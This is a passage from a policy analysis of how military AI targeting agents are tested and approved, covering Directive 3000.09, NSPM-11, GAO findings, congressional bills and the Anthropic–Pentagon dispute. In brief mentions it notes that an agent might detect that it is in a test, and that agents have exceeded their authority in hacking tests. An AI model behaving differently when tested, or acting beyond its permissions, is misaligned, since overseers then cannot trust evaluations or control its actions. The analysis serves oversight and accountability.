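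For stage 6, the army would give the agent two real drones to redirect, since it would probably realize it was in a test if its commands never had any effect. A separate group of analysts would investigate all its nominations and a random sample of the sites it rejected. If they found no protected buildings among 3,000 nominations, they could conclude that it nominates one less than about once in every 1,000 nominations, assuming that they noticed every mistake and that the nominations were independent. At 20 minutes each, investigating 3,000 nominations would take 1,000 hours, which would occupy about two analysts full-time for the three months.

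If the agent passes, the army could start using it in one headquarters, with the officer still approving every strike. If the army later switched to a new model, it would have to restart testing from stage 1, although it could run the early stages in days if it had kept the simulator and a supply of unused cases. Changing the display would require repeating only the team trial. If the enemy started using a new kind of decoy, the army would have to repeat the trial against the opposing force, even if the software had not changed.

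## Who must approve a system, and under what rules

Even after passing all six stages of that test plan, the launcher agent would need approval from someone with the authority to put it into service. In the United States, the approving official depends on how the system is classified. The same software may need two approvals from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, or no review by them at all.

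### From design to fielding

Suppose the Army wants to connect the agent to a rocket battery and let it fire at launchers in one valley without asking anyone. That would make it an autonomous weapon under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2023 policy usually called Directive 3000.09. Three officials would have to approve it before formal development and three before troops use it, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

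| Step | Who is responsible | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary legal review | Military lawyers | Nothing in the design already makes the weapon unlawful |
| First senior review | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment, limits the harm from failures and comes with a realistic test plan |
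| Developmental testing | The programme's engineers | The system does what its designers specified |
| Operational testing | Military testers, with ordinary soldiers as the crew | It works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy |
| Final legal review | Military lawyers | The weapon is lawful in its intended use |
| Second senior review | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | The tests, training and displays are good enough to field it |

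The lawyers who review a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it at military targets only. They can answer these questions for an ordinary rocket from its specifications and firing trials. If the weapon is an agent that picks its own targets, the third answer depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, such as a bus for a launcher. The lawyers can't finish their review until testers have measured that error rate. Their approval covers the weapon in general, and commanders still need legal advice on how they use it.

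The senior reviewers work for the department that wants the weapon, though not for the office building it. One of them is Emil Michael, the under secretary who told the Senate that the directive needs updating. Congress checks from outside the department, mostly after decisions are made. Basumallik and colleagues write that the Pentagon must send the defence committees a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

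The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an "urgent military need". A law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reasons for it, the weapon involved and how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. In the war with Iran, US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days. If a waiver were issued on the first day of a similar war, Congress might not learn of it until most of the strikes were over.

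### How the same software avoids senior review

Small changes in what a system does can remove the need for senior review.

| What the software does | How the directive treats it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at launchers in the valley by itself | Autonomous weapon | Twice |
| Prepares each strike and waits for an officer's approval | Semi-autonomous weapon | None, if it has no autonomous mode |
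| Shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed base while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | None |
| Lists likely launchers on an officer's screen | Probably not a weapon system | None, because the directive doesn't apply |
| Breaks into enemy computers by itself | Cyber capability | None, because the directive doesn't apply |

The same program could recognise launchers in the first, second and fourth rows. If it mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, it will do so in all three. The second and fourth versions do not need senior review because an officer can stop a mistaken strike, but that is a good reason only if the officer has a realistic chance of noticing the mistake.

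By excluding cyber tools, the directive leaves out the kind of AI agent that most needs a review, since nearly all the evidence of agents exceeding their authority comes from hacking tests. Other rules govern military hacking, but many are secret.

The directive covers AI that is part of a weapon, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that it doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. The directive does leave out AI used for decision support, and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to start filling that gap, though slowly. Under the December 2025 law, a Pentagon team must write a common method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Maven has more than 100,000 users, well above the law's threshold of 500 users a year, so it must be assessed by the January deadline, which falls 22 months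 after the strike on the school in Minab.

An agent used only by one 20-person targeting team would fall below the threshold, however many strikes it influenced. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also point out that Congress set no minimum performance standard and left key terms undefined, so the Pentagon will largely decide what counts as passing.

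Some threshold for approval seems reasonable. If three busy Pentagon officials had to approve every shared map and fuel calculator, they would have little time to review the programs that choose targets. But the number of users is a poor measure of danger. Better measures would be how many strikes depend on a program's output and how easily an officer could spot a mistake in it.

### The order to rewrite the directive

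NSPM-11, President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. By early December no new text was public, so people outside the government could not tell whether or how it had changed. Hegseth may have issued an update without announcing it, as NDTV reports the Pentagon did with its April targeting doctrine. Congress may know more, because an earlier law entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

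The White House gave only general instructions for the update, which should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and fit the rest of the memorandum. Trump didn't tell Hegseth to abolish the senior reviews or to extend them to decision support. The previous update may not have changed much either. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own account, says the directive's core stayed the same. The yearly review that Trump ordered could matter more in the long run, since the Pentagon took more than ten years to fully revise the first version.

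Other parts of the memorandum affect decision support more directly. All AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, whether or not it is a weapon. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". A system whose strikes an officer can veto would meet that definition, and so might one that an officer reprogrammes only after learning of a bad strike. The agencies also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and officials will publish those methods "where appropriate".

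Trump also rescinded Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and the guidance that accompanied it. That guidance had listed uses of AI that agencies must avoid, including removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and had set minimum checks for other risky uses. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, both within 90 days.

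Civil liberties groups and former officials disagree about how much protection this removed. EPIC, a privacy organisation, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that it isn't deregulation. Nguyen is right that the memorandum keeps some duties, since it requires testing. But Trump withdrew a public list of prohibited uses, and if its replacement is in the classified annex, outsiders can't check whether agencies obey it.

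### Whether the Pentagon follows its own rules

The best public evidence on compliance is a 14 October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials building 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story carried by KJZZ.

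Those tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they aren't binding and that some of the projects were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets. The sample is also so small that, even if the GAO had chosen the projects at random, four out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects.

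Three of the 10 officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service. That may be the more serious finding, because a target-recognition program that works in summer can fail in snow, and without monitoring the army will find out late. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which is probably good news because it shows that those teams had looked for risks.

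The Pentagon division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire 10 people but had filled only three of the posts by February. Together, those three could spend little more than two working days a year on each of the more than 300 projects. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define more clearly what its AI oversight body does. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out. The GAO's finding that the Pentagon "is unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" gives reason to doubt that it will fix the shortage.

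The office that oversees operational testing has lost people too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work was redundant or not required by law, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon then asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds for 2027. The budget cut hasn't taken effect because the department is running on the previous year's funding levels until 11 December.

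Neither cut stops testing, because the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which run most of the trials. The central office approves their plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on the results, so with fewer people it is less likely to notice if a service has tested its agent only against easy decoys.

Hegseth answers critics by arguing that checks cause harmful delays. In a January speech at SpaceX, he repeated his strategy's claim that slowness is the greater risk, and called it "unacceptable" that the department works in staffing and committee cycles lasting months or years. His argument is strongest during a war, when soldiers may die waiting for a tool that would have protected them.

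An invented example shows when he would be right. Suppose a system that shoots down attack drones would save two soldiers a week, and the reviews take six months, so 52 soldiers die who could have been saved. If the reviewers have a one-in-ten chance of finding and fixing a flaw that would have killed 200 people, they save 20 lives on average, so the army should field the system at once. In peacetime the delay causes no deaths, so the same reviews are well worth doing.

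But "two soldiers a week" is an estimate, which the army would check by testing the system. If the system doesn't work, the delay does no harm and keeps the army from depending on it. The directive's waiver already covers urgent wartime needs, because the deputy secretary can skip the senior reviews for one system without weakening them for the others. By contrast, cutting the staff who test and advise saves time on every system, including those that nobody needs urgently.

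### Congress's defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's review process and its phrase about human judgment into law. A defence secretary could then no longer abolish the reviews on their own authority. According to the Arms Control Association, covered systems would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and take over manually. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses in one place. It could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the draft does not include one senator's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

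The same committee text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It would have the test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, check that systems work against "adaptive adversaries".

Most of the text follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill would extend the review to "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, with some exemptions (U.S. Senate, 2026). If that wording survives, it could subject a system like Maven to review for the first time. Much would depend on the exemptions, because with too few, the review would also cover the fuel calculators.

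It is far from certain that any of this will become law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed, and the Senate hasn't returned to the bill, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise. Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*, described the talks as still under way on 28 November.

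If Congress doesn't pass a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats won both houses in November, and Reed is in line to lead the Senate committee, so his proposals would probably return. The president could still veto them.

### Whether the supplier or the state sets the limits

Some of the draft bill's limits match those the AI company Anthropic tried to set by contract. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would ban the use of AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States.

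Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks when Hegseth, in his January strategy, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models aren't reliable enough to run such weapons, but he didn't claim that the weapons are always wrong. The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI for either purpose, but that no company could dictate how it conducts operations.

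On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic illegally for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under a different law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding the company from its contracts in the meantime. Both rulings were preliminary, and later rulings may have changed the legal situation.

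The Pentagon has a strong argument that the government should decide, rather than the company supplying the model. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company may know little about the secret operation its model is supporting. A supplier that can switch off a model could do so during a battle. Trump addressed that danger in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The exceptions reflect the government's weak position. Nguyen describes it as a customer that cannot replicate the technology or easily stop using it.

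A contract term is different from an off switch. A company that makes rocket motors may refuse to certify them below −40°C, and this isn't seen as usurping military authority, because the company knows better than its customer when its motors will explode. Amodei's exception for autonomous weapons was partly a technical limit of this kind. His exception for surveillance was more of a political judgment, so the case for leaving that decision to elected officials is stronger, provided that they make rules the public can see.

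The distinction is harder to draw for AI models than for rocket motors. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to choose human targets, the limit would be part of the product, and an agency could argue that this gives a supplier the power to "prevent use" of the system. The Pentagon would then have to buy another model or have this one retrained, and run new tests in either case.

A supplier's limit also protects people only if other suppliers set the same one. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Under the wording it published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That wording alone excludes very little, because the directive requires human judgment but doesn't require a person to control each attack. OpenAI said it would also run its models only in the cloud, which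 would keep them off the weapons themselves. Companies can also drop their limits, as Google did in February 2025 when it abandoned its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

### Rules outside the United States

The most widely accepted duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

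"Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". A state could reasonably conclude that software that selects targets for a whole campaign is part of its method of warfare and needs a review. But each state decides for itself whether a review is needed, nobody inspects the result, and the protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews. Very few publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether China or Russia has ever rejected a system.

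British rules cover decision support more clearly than the American directive does. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", though it didn't rule out AI in weapons. Rules it published in 2024 apply to AI throughout defence, including planning and analysis tools, and make a senior person accountable for the risks. The rules are internal, and the ministry judges its own compliance.

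The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's member states kept authority over those matters. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and to the police, the Act covers the police's use of it but not the army's.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention with 128 member countries. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva for a conference they hold every five years. According to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that draws on Reuters, The Guardian and other outlets, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The Swiss chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding agreement, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one.

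The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. The members will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. They chose that word because some countries rejected "negotiate". The supporters of binding rules got their two-year timetable, but the instrument may create no legal duties. Britain was among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to The Guardian. Every member also has to agree to the instrument. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberately wasting time at the conference, and Russia will be able to do so again.

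Countries that lose patience could write a treaty outside the current talks, as countries did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 after similar talks stalled. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve.

### What developers' safety thresholds leave out

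Public approval rules are missing, but the companies that build the models have their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or better protection against theft, before proceeding.

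These thresholds measure whether a model could help somebody cause a catastrophe, not whether an army can rely on its judgment. The program in the launcher example, which gave 90% confidence ratings and was right 60% of the time, would cross none of them. A model could stay below every threshold while treating an outdated database entry as fact or overrating how likely a blurred truck is to be a launcher.

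In cyber operations, the developer's and the army's purposes can conflict directly. If a company removes its filters for a military hacking unit, the safeguard that justified releasing the model is gone, and the unit has to supply its own safeguards. Under current American rules, neither the developer's framework nor Directive 3000.09 would specify what those should be.
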